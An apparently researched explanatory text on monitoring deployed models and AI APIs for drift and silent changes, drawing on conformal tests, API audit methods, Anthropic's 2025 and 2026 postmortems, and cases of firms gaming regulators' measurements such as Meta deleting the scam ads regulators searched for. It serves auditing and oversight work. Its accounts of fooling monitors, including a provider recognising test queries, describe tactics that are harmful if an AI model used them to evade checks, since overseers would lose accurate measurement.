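A conformal martingale is a bet that recent cases are stranger than earlier ones. The monitor gives each case a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's error or the distance from past requests, and ranks it among the earlier scores. Every rank is equally likely if nothing has changed, but if strange cases keep arriving, a gambler who bets on them makes money.

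*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a bet that multiplies the stake by $1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$, where $p$ is the share of scores at least as strange as the new one. Setting $\epsilon = -1$ bets that new cases will be strange. A request stranger than 97% of the others has $p = 0.03$ and multiplies the stake by 1.47.

Conformal martingales can detect a change without a theory of what might go wrong, but they also respond to harmless changes. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the martingales behaved much the same during slow harmless and slow harmful drifts, and reliably caught only sharp changes. The evidence of a change could also fade as the new cases became normal.

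*WATCH* deals with part of this by reweighting past cases to match mild changes in the inputs. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, whom its sepsis model handles well, the method adjusts and does not raise an alarm. It is meant to raise one if patients are much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill. Prinster and colleagues later added an assumption missing from their theory, and say the experimental results still hold.

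Standard conformal martingales assume exchangeability, meaning that the cases would be just as likely in any other order. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested what happens when this assumption is false. They monitored a program that corrected forecasts of electricity use, traffic, weather and similar series. The monitor had a 5% false-alarm limit, so at most about 7 of the 135 runs would be expected to raise an alarm if the assumption held and nothing changed, but all 135 did.

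Some of those alarms may have been right, because the researchers did not claim that the real data were stable. But two further checks suggest that most were probably false. On simulated scores in random order, the same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On simulated data with no drift, it raised one in all 60 runs when the scores came from the program's own corrections. This second check does not show which part of the program was responsible.

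The alarms also made the program adapt faster, which raised its error to 12 times that of the unmonitored version during a disturbance in the weather data. Han and Qu tested only one configuration, but their advice to try a monitor on stable data first is easy to follow. The insurer could run its monitor on last year's reviewed files in random order and then in their original order. If alarms appear only in the original order, the cause may be a seasonal pattern or a real change, and the insurer should find out which before using the monitor on new files.

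Monitoring the insurer's random reviews is less likely to cause false alarms than monitoring the raw stream of requests. Similar requests from one clinic arrive together in the stream, but the clinicians review a random selection from the whole month.

### Input-drift scores

Many organisations track a score for how much the inputs have moved. A common one is the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each category now ($a_i$) with the share at release ($b_i$):

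$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}.$$

By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. If the insurer's share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 35%, the index is

$$0.05 \ln\frac{0.35}{0.30} - 0.05 \ln\frac{0.65}{0.70} \approx 0.011.$$

That is far below 0.1, yet the insurer had decided to investigate at that point. The index would not come near 0.1 until the share reached about 45%, and by then the tool would wrongly refuse 60 more patients a month. The conventional limits don't depend on the harm a shift causes or the number of cases behind it.

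The index also cannot detect concept drift, because it uses only the requests. But it is available the same day and can catch a broken data feed months before a CUSUM would, so the insurer should keep using it as a signal to review some files.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, shows how little such dashboards can reveal about a model. Xu used records of US mortgages bought by Freddie Mac and models that predict which borrowers will repay early. The study kept each month's loans and number of early repayments, but simulated which loans were repaid early as if the link between the model's scores and early repayment had never changed. The stability index was identical in every simulation because it depends only on the scores.

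Even a measure that uses outcomes varied a great deal because of noise. For a model retrained every year, the simulations reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in how well it ranked borrowers between 2004 and 2015, and 70% from 2016 to August 2025. The margins are wide (57% to 100% for the earlier period), but a team that responded to every dip would mostly have been reacting to noise. Xu's own rule, which restarts each month and runs for an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm, signalled in April 2018 that a model frozen in 2015 had declined.

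### The case for hypothesis testing in digital health

Hospitals often monitor their models with occasional manual checks of average performance. In their 2025 paper on medical models, Dolin and colleagues argue for formal hypothesis tests with stated error rates. A hospital would first test whether the data have changed since release. If they have, it would test whether performance has fallen by more than a margin $\tau$ chosen on clinical grounds:

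$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \le \tau \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau,$$

where $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the model's performance before and after release. It could also test performance against a fixed minimum. A regulator can repeat such a test and get the same answer, which is hard to do with a clinician's impression that the model has got worse.

Dolin and colleagues reject three alternatives, but each has something to offer:

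- Continual learning updates the model as new cases arrive. It can respond to a change with the next batch, but it needs a steady supply of correct answers, and regulators cannot easily audit a model that is different every day. It can also learn from noise and get worse unnoticed. However, it is a way to respond to change and not to detect it, so a hospital could use it together with a test.
- Bayesian change-point detection calculates the probability that a change has happened, and when. A manager may find "an 80% chance that the tool declined in March" more useful than a rejected hypothesis. The method needs a starting belief about how often changes occur, which Dolin and colleagues consider rarely reliable in medicine. An insurer with years of records on similar tools might have a reasonable one.
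- Conformal methods make few assumptions about the data, but Dolin and colleagues object that exchangeability is fragile in hospitals and that the alarms do not show which patients are affected. The results of Han and Qu support the first objection. But the proposed hypothesis tests also assume independent cases within each period, and a test of average performance doesn't identify the affected patients either.

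The proposal's basic test compares two periods once. A hospital that repeats it every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dolin and colleagues mention sequential testing as a way to save labels, but it is also needed to control false alarms when the test is repeated. They are right to call for stated error rates, and a betting test or a CUSUM meets that requirement better than repeating a one-off test every month.

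### Many groups and measures at once

If the insurer tests four measures for each of five patient groups every month at the 5% significance level, and the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is 64%.

Watching only the overall figure can miss a problem confined to one group. Suppose a group receives 5% of refusals, and the share of its refusals that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The overall share rises only to 11%, and the CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would take nearly four years on average to raise an alarm. Li found the same effect in an experiment with a mild decline in one topic. Separate monitors detected the decline, but a single monitor for all topics never did, at any of three sampling rates.

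The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted error by the number of charts. With 20 betting tests and a total limit of 5%, each needs a stake of

$$\frac{20}{0.05} = €400$$

instead of €20. Stakes grow exponentially when the tool has declined, so this costs less than it seems. At 15% wrong refusals, a gambler needs about 245 reviews to reach €20 and 490 to reach €400. Twenty times as many charts double the delay.

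The shortage of files in small groups is a bigger problem. For the group at 30%, a gambler who bet on that level would need about 39 files to reach €400. The monthly sample of 80 contains about four files from this group, so the alarm would take ten months. If clinicians read 20 of the group's files each month, the alarm would take two months, and the insurer could weight the files to keep the overall estimate correct.

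With hundreds of charts, Bonferroni's correction becomes too strict. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. With one of them, e-BH, the stake required for an alarm falls as more charts show evidence of a change. With 20 charts and a 5% limit, a single chart must reach €400 to raise an alarm, but two charts must reach only €200 each, and four only €100 each. Limiting the false discovery rate makes sense if an alarm only leads someone to read more files. It makes less sense if each alarm suspends the tool for a group of patients, because even one false alarm then does harm, however many true ones accompany it.

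The insurer could instead reserve half of the 5% for the chart of the overall share of wrong refusals. That chart would then need a stake of €40 and about 300 reviews instead of 490. The other 19 charts would share the rest and need €760 each, which would make them about 11% slower. The insurer has to choose this split before the first results arrive, because an analyst who has already seen which chart is rising can find a reason to give it the larger share.

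## Tell a changed system from a changed world

Suppose the insurer's refusal rate rises from 20% to 26%, or 1,200 more refusals a month. The alarm detects the change but doesn't identify its cause. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose records show a sudden drop in visits from younger customers. An advertising campaign may have temporarily brought in older shoppers, a competitor's sale may have drawn the younger ones away, or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records. The shop can wait for a campaign to end, may have to retrain its model after a real change in the market, and has to repair corrupted records. Retraining on corrupted records would build the fault into the next model.

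### The order of checks

The insurer should work through five possible causes, starting with those that are quick to check and could spoil the later comparisons.

| Check | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Data faults | The rise begins on one day and comes from one field, form or laboratory |
| System version | The same past requests now get different decisions |
| Case mix | Some kinds of request have become more common, and the old version refuses more of the new requests too |
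| Relation of cases to outcomes | The mix is stable and identical requests get the same decisions, but clinicians find more wrong refusals |
| Conduct of staff and applicants | Staff overrule the tool more or less often, or clinics describe similar patients differently |

The check for data faults comes first because they can look like a change in the requests. For example, a laboratory's switch of glucose units would skew the results of both the old and new versions of the tool, so an analyst who missed it would conclude that patients had changed. Comparing a few dozen of the clinics' original files with what the tool received would reveal the fault.

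A version check has to cover more than the version number, because the provider may have changed the refusal threshold, replaced a list of drug codes or changed a server setting without updating that number.

Concept drift alone cannot raise a fixed tool's refusal rate, so it is a possible cause only when the alarm is about wrong refusals. Even then, the reviewers may have become stricter. To check, the insurer can ask them to judge 200 of last year's files again, using last year's guidelines. If they find clearly more wrong refusals than last year's reviewers found in the same files, the standard of review has changed.

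Conduct comes last because it takes longest to establish and can be mistaken for a change in the case mix. If requests start mentioning severe pain twice as often, patients may be sicker, or clinics may have learned which words get requests approved. The patients' other medical claims can help distinguish the two.

Finding one cause doesn't rule out others. A laboratory fault that affects 200 requests a month cannot account for all 1,200 extra refusals, so the insurer should check that the causes it has found explain the whole rise.

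### Splitting the rise between requests and system

Suppose the data are sound and the provider released a new version during the period. The insurer has archived the old version and runs it on the new requests. It refuses 23% of them, so the rise splits into

$$\underbrace{(23\% - 20\%)}_{\text{requests}} + \underbrace{(26\% - 23\%)}_{\text{system}} = 6 \text{ points}.$$

Three points come from the requests and three from the system, or 600 refusals a month each.

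The analyst could also have begun by running the new version on the old requests. Suppose it refuses 22% of those:

| | Old requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 23% |
| New version | 22% | 26% |

By this route, the system accounts for two points (20% to 22%) and the requests for four (22% to 26%). Both calculations are correct.

They differ because the two changes reinforce each other. Suppose knee operations grew from 20% to 30% of requests. The old version refuses 44% of them and the new version 54%, while both refuse 14% of everything else. The new version's extra strictness adds two points to the refusal rate when knee operations are 20% of requests, and three points when they are 30%. The disputed point is the extra strictness applied to the extra knee requests:

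$$(54\% - 44\%) \times (30\% - 20\%) = 1\%.$$

An analyst can divide that point equally and report 3.5 points for the requests and 2.5 for the system, but choosing the order that fits the question is usually more useful. The answer is a fall of three points if the board wants to know what restoring the old version would do now, and a rise of two if it wants to know what the update would have done had the requests stayed the same. A third cause, such as staff overruling the tool less often, would bring the number of possible orders to six.

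The split also assumes that the system does not affect which requests clinics submit. If clinics resubmit requests that the new version refused, the system has caused some of the change that the calculation attributes to the requests. The insurer can remove repeat requests and run the comparison again, but reworded requests are harder to remove. The split also does not show whether the extra refusals are right.

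### Replay sets, side-by-side running, staged release and comparison groups

A replay set is a fixed set of past cases that the insurer runs through the system repeatedly to see whether its answers change. Because the cases stay the same, a changed answer from a fixed tool means that something in the system has changed. A replay set of 500 past requests has a 99% chance of showing at least one changed answer if the change affects one request in 100, but only a 39% chance if it affects one in 1,000.

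The set also goes out of date, so it contains no requests for a treatment that clinics introduced last month. If the insurer feeds the cases straight into the tool, the insurer will miss faults in the forms and data feeds that ordinary requests pass through.

In side-by-side running, both versions receive every live request, but only one version's decisions take effect. Suppose the new version refuses 800 requests that the old one would approve, and approves 200 that the old one would refuse. The new version refuses 600 more requests overall, which raises the refusal rate by three percentage points, but 1,000 patients would get a different decision. To judge which version is better, clinicians need to read files only from those 1,000, because both versions make the same decisions on the rest.

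The insurer pays to run two systems, and the old one may not be able to process a new form. The insurer also can't learn how clinics and patients would respond to decisions they never received.

Staged release does produce real reactions. The insurer gives the new version a random 5% of requests, or 1,000 a month, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. But problems take longer to detect in such a small group. If the new version refuses 26% of requests and the old one 23%, the 3-point gap would barely exceed the margin of error after a month, which is about 2.8 points. The clinicians' sample of 80 refusals would include only four or five from the new version.

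When the insurer has no archived version, it can use a comparison group, such as a region that still uses the old version. If refusals there rose from 20% to 23% over the same months, the other three points in the updated region probably came from the update. This assumes the two regions' refusal rates would have changed equally without the update. A large new employer in one region would break that assumption, so the insurer should check how closely the two rates moved together in the previous year. If the provider updated the tool everywhere at once, there is no comparison group.

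### Detecting an unannounced change from outside

If the tool runs on the provider's servers, the insurer may have no archived version and no notice of updates. The insurer sends requests through an API, an interface that lets one program query another, and sees only the answers. If the tool uses a fixed scoring formula, a replay set is enough to detect an update, because the same request should get the same score until the formula changes. A language model can answer the same question differently even without an update, so the insurer has to compare many answers statistically.

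Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a comparison. They collect answers to the same prompts from the API and from a reference, which can be the model's published weights or the same API at an earlier date. They then compare pairs of answers position by position and count the matches. In simplified form, the distance between the two sources is

$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \bar{k}_{\text{API,API}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{ref,API}},$$

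where each $\bar{k}$ is the average number of matches for that kind of pair. If two answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 15, then $D = 20 + 20 - 30 = 10$. To see whether chance could produce a distance that large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and recalculate it.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The altered models had been watermarked or quantized, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save money. The test was much worse at detecting the mildest reduction in precision, from 32 to 16 bits.

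In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular company. They flagged 11 because their outputs differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse, since the size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on a coding task. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses this connection. Its code and data are public, so others can repeat the audit.

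*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less encouraging results. The test detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and its detection rate was often no higher than its false-alarm rate. Answers from the same model could also differ a lot when companies used different software to run it, so an alarm may mean that the provider changed the software rather than the model.

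### Cheaper tests

Repeating that test every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper one, which sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. It uses the probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because servers process several users' queries together, so the method compares averages over many queries.

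The method works only where the API returns those probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's answer. It searches for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. At the lowest randomness setting, even a tiny change in the model can change which of the two it outputs.

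The insurer could use this idea by adding to its replay set requests that score almost exactly at the refusal line. Those requests would reveal small changes sooner, but they would overstate how many ordinary patients a change affects.

The costs below are for hourly monitoring at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The score is roughly the chance that a method rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

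| Method | Answers per hour | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 25 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 1 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts | 15 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first two scores come from the 2025 paper and the third from the 2026 paper, which used a different set of models, so the gap between 0.92 and 0.90 means little. Both papers also included very small changes, such as a single step of extra training, which model equality testing was unlikely to detect with so few answers.

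These methods are harder to validate on commercial services because providers rarely confirm a change. The 2025 study followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of the four providers the researchers contacted about earlier suspicions, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The 2026 study found persistent changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected queries for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

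In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) use more queries, 800 short ones per check, and add up the evidence with e-values. In controlled trials, they detected a new model, new software and quantization at the next hourly check, but needed 18 checks to detect a small change in the randomness setting, from 0.7 to 0.6. In live monitoring, one provider confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Another provider's answers changed at nearly every check, so the alarms were little help in working out when anything had happened.

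*KBF* (2026) raises the same problem for relay services, which pass queries on to other companies' models. These services change their arrangements so often that an auditor can hardly collect a stable set of past answers for comparison.

### Changes that affect only some requests

A provider might send only some queries to a cheaper model. If it does this to a share $\epsilon$ of queries, and a substitute answer gives itself away with probability $q$, the number of queries needed to see at least one such answer with probability $1-\delta$ is about

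$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}.$$

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applies this formula to a small model when a 4-bit version gave 10% of the answers. With a suitable prompt, $q$ was 0.42, so about 72 queries were enough. With a prompt that allowed little variation, $q$ was 0.06, barely above the 5% rate of false signs, and the test did not work.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish such mixing from legitimate changes in settings. A new setting tends to shift all the answers slightly, whereas mixing leaves most of them unchanged and adds a few that look very unlikely for the advertised model.

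A provider could also recognise the test queries and use the original model only for those, so auditors need queries that look like ordinary ones.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

A model can also get worse without anyone replacing it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution from drift under an unchanged label, where the provider considers the model to be the same throughout. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case of the latter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced complaints about poor answers to three faults in the systems that run them:

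- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of requests until a routine change on 29 August sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, after 30 days, but took until 18 September to complete it on every platform.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. It affected two models until 28 August and a third until 2 September.
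- In late August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The model sometimes failed to consider the most probable next word. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

Anthropic gives no share of requests for the last two. The figures it does give are its own, and an average can understate what individuals experienced. While the routing fault lasted, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were then likely to go there too. An earlier status notice, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, mentioned only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests.

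Anthropic already ran benchmarks, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. It says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. The decline was also hard to detect because few requests were affected. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, a sample of 250 answers would contain about two affected ones.

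Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. A workaround from December 2024 had also hidden the compiler fault until engineers removed the workaround.

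A log that recorded only "Sonnet 4" would have shown no change. When a system runs on many machines, the record for each case should also include the server group and its configuration, so analysts can compare answers between groups. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

### Later accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time, rather than one large fault. A user, johnzfitch, disputes how complete that search was. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, he says that a fault had been in the program since a release on 1 October 2025 and was still there when he reported it in January 2026.

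In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed another decline to three changes in the product built around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how much the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
| Fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April |

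The account does not include the share of requests affected. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. Two unrelated internal experiments made the deletion fault hard to reproduce. Anthropic also admitted that too few of its staff used the public version of the program.

The API was unaffected, so an outsider who tested only the API would have found nothing wrong. Records of actual use were more informative. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had moved from researching a problem first towards editing straight away (InfoQ, 2026). The symptoms she reported closely match Anthropic's account, although it does not confirm all her claims. The insurer could look for a similar change in its own records if it stores the tool's full answers as well as its decisions.

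## Know how regulated firms adapt to being measured

It is harder to find out why a figure changed when the firm that compiles it gains from the change. Suppose a regulator starts to publish each insurer's share of wrong refusals, and within a year the insurer's figure falls from 10% to 7%. The tool may have improved, but the insurer could also have changed one of these:

- Timing: the regulator samples refusals from the first week of each month, so the insurer leaves doubtful requests until the second.
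- Definitions: the insurer no longer counts a refusal as wrong if the patient later received some other treatment.
- The population reported on: it leaves out files with a missing document, which tend to be the difficult ones.
- What the inspector sees: a senior nurse rereads the sampled files and reverses the worst refusals before the regulator opens them.
- Whether the rule applies: the rule covers automated refusals, so an employee now clicks "confirm" on each one and the insurer reports a human decision.

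A firm can also change its real conduct, which is usually what the regulator wanted.

### Adaptation that a rule is meant to produce

When an insurer retrains its tool because the regulator publishes error rates, it has adapted to being measured, and the rule has worked. Fewer patients are wrongly refused treatment, including those whose files are never sampled. If a nurse instead corrects only the 80 sampled files, the published error rate improves just as much, but the other 3,920 refused patients don't benefit.

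A regulator can therefore look for evasion by comparing the cases it measures with similar cases it doesn't. Evasion of this kind can be legal, since the rules may allow the nurse to reread whatever she likes. Real changes in conduct can also be unwelcome. For example, the insurer could reduce its wrong refusals by dropping coverage of the treatments that cause most of the disputes.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

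The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on particles in the air. To save money, the agency lets many monitors run only one day in six, on dates it publishes before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compares those days with the other five, using satellite readings from the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013. The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends.

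Coincidence is unlikely because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often. Zou also found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Nobody near either group had a reason to respond to the schedule. At 490 sites where a monitor shut down permanently, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor operated and disappeared afterwards. Pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored and hardly changed on the others, so polluters had probably been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than just moving them to other days.

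The gap also grew with the risk of a penalty. It exceeded 7% after months in which a county's pollution was above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and disappeared when pollution was far below the limit. If ground readings moved in proportion and the gap lasted, a county with a true average of 15.5 would report about 14.6 and meet the limit.

The EPA penalises counties, so a single factory has little reason to cut back alone. Local governments have more reason, and they can issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. An official could defend any single warning, because the air was bad and the warning may have helped. The monitoring schedule's influence is visible only when all 6,232 warnings are examined together, and it seems to have affected about 100 of them. That is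 probably too few to explain the whole gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days, and satellite data can't show who else cut back.

A monitor can also miss high-pollution days because somebody turns it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on pollution-alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors, using methods designed for large numbers of tests, and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Equipment failures in smoggy weather might also explain the missing samples, but maintenance records could help rule that out.

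### Meta's Ad Library

Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search the ads on its platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. In *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (December 2025), Reuters reported from internal documents that Japanese regulators had used these searches as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. In 2024, its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. One memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days.

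Japan did not impose the requirement. Meta then drew up keyword lists for other countries. The lists were "meant to mimic what regulators may search for", according to one document. Meta staff wrote that they wanted to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that removing scam ads from the library misled anyone. He told Reuters that staff also removed the ads from Meta's platforms, and that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

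The deletions could have protected users and misled regulators at the same time. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam ads and the regulator's usual searches find 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 1,000, it removes a tenth of the scams, but the regulator's searches now find none. Stone's inference from the library to the platforms works only if the searches find a representative sample, and they stop doing so once staff repeatedly delete the ads those searches find. The fall in user reports is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the searches, but the figure comes from Meta and doesn't show Japan separately. The documents are strong evidence of what the staff were trying to do, but much weaker evidence of how many scam ads the regulators missed.

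Taiwan changed Meta's actual conduct by requiring large platforms to verify all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatening a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta complied. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell 96% over a year in which it also introduced its own scanning system and a complaints portal.

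When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in other countries, and according to one document, the harm would move with them. A regulator who looked only at Taiwan would have seen genuine compliance, and would have needed figures from other countries to see the harm.

### Diagnosis codes and bank capital

Firms can also improve a figure by describing the same facts differently. Medicare, for example, pays private insurers more for patients with more serious diagnoses, so that insurers have less reason to avoid sick people. The insurers report those diagnoses themselves. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimates that patients in private plans get risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors.

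The two programmes attract different patients, so comparing the average patient in each would not have revealed the effect of coding. One way Geruso and Layton separated coding from patient selection was to look at the average risk score across a whole market as private plans gained members. Suppose half the patients in a market have a risk score of 0.8 and half have 1.2, for an average of 1.0. If the healthier half joins private plans, the average in each programme changes, but the market average stays at 1.0. If the plans also add 10% to every score, their members go from 0.8 to 0.88 and the market average rises to 1.04. Patients switching programmes cannot cause that rise. In the real data, older people's scores rose as private plans gained market share.

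An insurer could answer that its doctors record real illnesses that other doctors leave out. That may be true of some of the extra diagnoses, since doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to record every illness. Taxpayers pay for the difference either way. The University of Texas at Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015) puts the cost at more than $2 billion. Scores were highest at the insurers most closely integrated with doctors. This fits the theory, because an insurer needs a doctor to make the diagnosis. Geruso recommends that payment formulas give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate.

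European banks had a similar opportunity in 2011, when the European Banking Authority ran an exercise to raise their capital. A bank calculates its regulatory capital by adjusting the equity in its accounts. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* that banks substantially increased their regulatory capital by reducing these adjustments, without a matching rise in equity or any fall in risk. The size of the effect varied a lot between countries, which suggests that some national authorities tolerated the practice.

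### Banks' estimates of their own risk

Banks can also influence the value-at-risk estimates that supervisors backtest and that help set the banks' capital requirements. A bank that underestimates its risk needs less capital today and faces a penalty only if losses exceed the estimate often enough over the next year. Underestimating looks most attractive to a bank that is short of capital.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested this with 497 quarterly observations of large US, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. A correct 99% model should produce about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, and the banks averaged 0.54. A supervisor who looked only at that average would have seen no problem, even though it was 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards.

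The financial crisis alone could have caused that jump, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself at other times and removed the effect of shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. A bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the quarter after its equity fell by one standard deviation. Greater risk-taking would not explain this, because a bank that takes more risk and reports it honestly would still average one exception in 100 days.

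Bad luck with a model might explain this pattern, since the banks that lost the most capital in 2008 may also have been the ones whose models failed in the crisis. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green zone (up to four exceptions in a year) and the yellow zone. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth. A bank with five has less to lose from another because it already faces much of the extra cost. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

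A bank with five exceptions may well have a slightly worse model than a bank with four, but model quality would have to drop sharply at exactly that point to explain the whole difference. The evidence is weaker because there are few cases, and most of the banks near the line probably got there between 2007 and 2009, since exceptions were very rare outside the crisis.

When the banks had less equity, their reported risk also responded less to recent market volatility, which suggests that they changed their models' assumptions. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with low equity tended to choose less conservative methods. A supervisor might approve each choice separately, so it is worth recording when a bank changes its method and how much capital it had at the time.

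### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The audit reports impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

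For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers in autumn 2023, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. These counts include two reports that employers later pointed out.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer considers only a tool's score and an interview, the law applies when the score counts for 51% of the decision but not when the two count equally. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer without a posted audit might not use a covered tool, might still be looking for an auditor or might have an audit that it has decided not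 to publish.

Nobody can calculate the compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. If it covers 20 of the 391, 18 audits mean 90% compliance, but if it covers 200, they mean 9%. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a lack of evidence that could mean either compliance or a breach. The sample also came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers.

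Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had actually changed its conduct by no longer using such tools for New York jobs, though it still used them elsewhere. Applicants in the city may be better or worse off, depending on whether the tool was more or less biased than the people who replaced it.

Some employers also have a reason to keep an audit private. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a poor impact ratio could help an applicant win a much larger discrimination claim. Of the 386 ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market would fall below 0.8, and several said some of their clients had paid for an audit and not posted it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their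 search. It did not reply to the researchers, and may have stopped using the tool.

### The city's review of the audits

The New York State Comptroller examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

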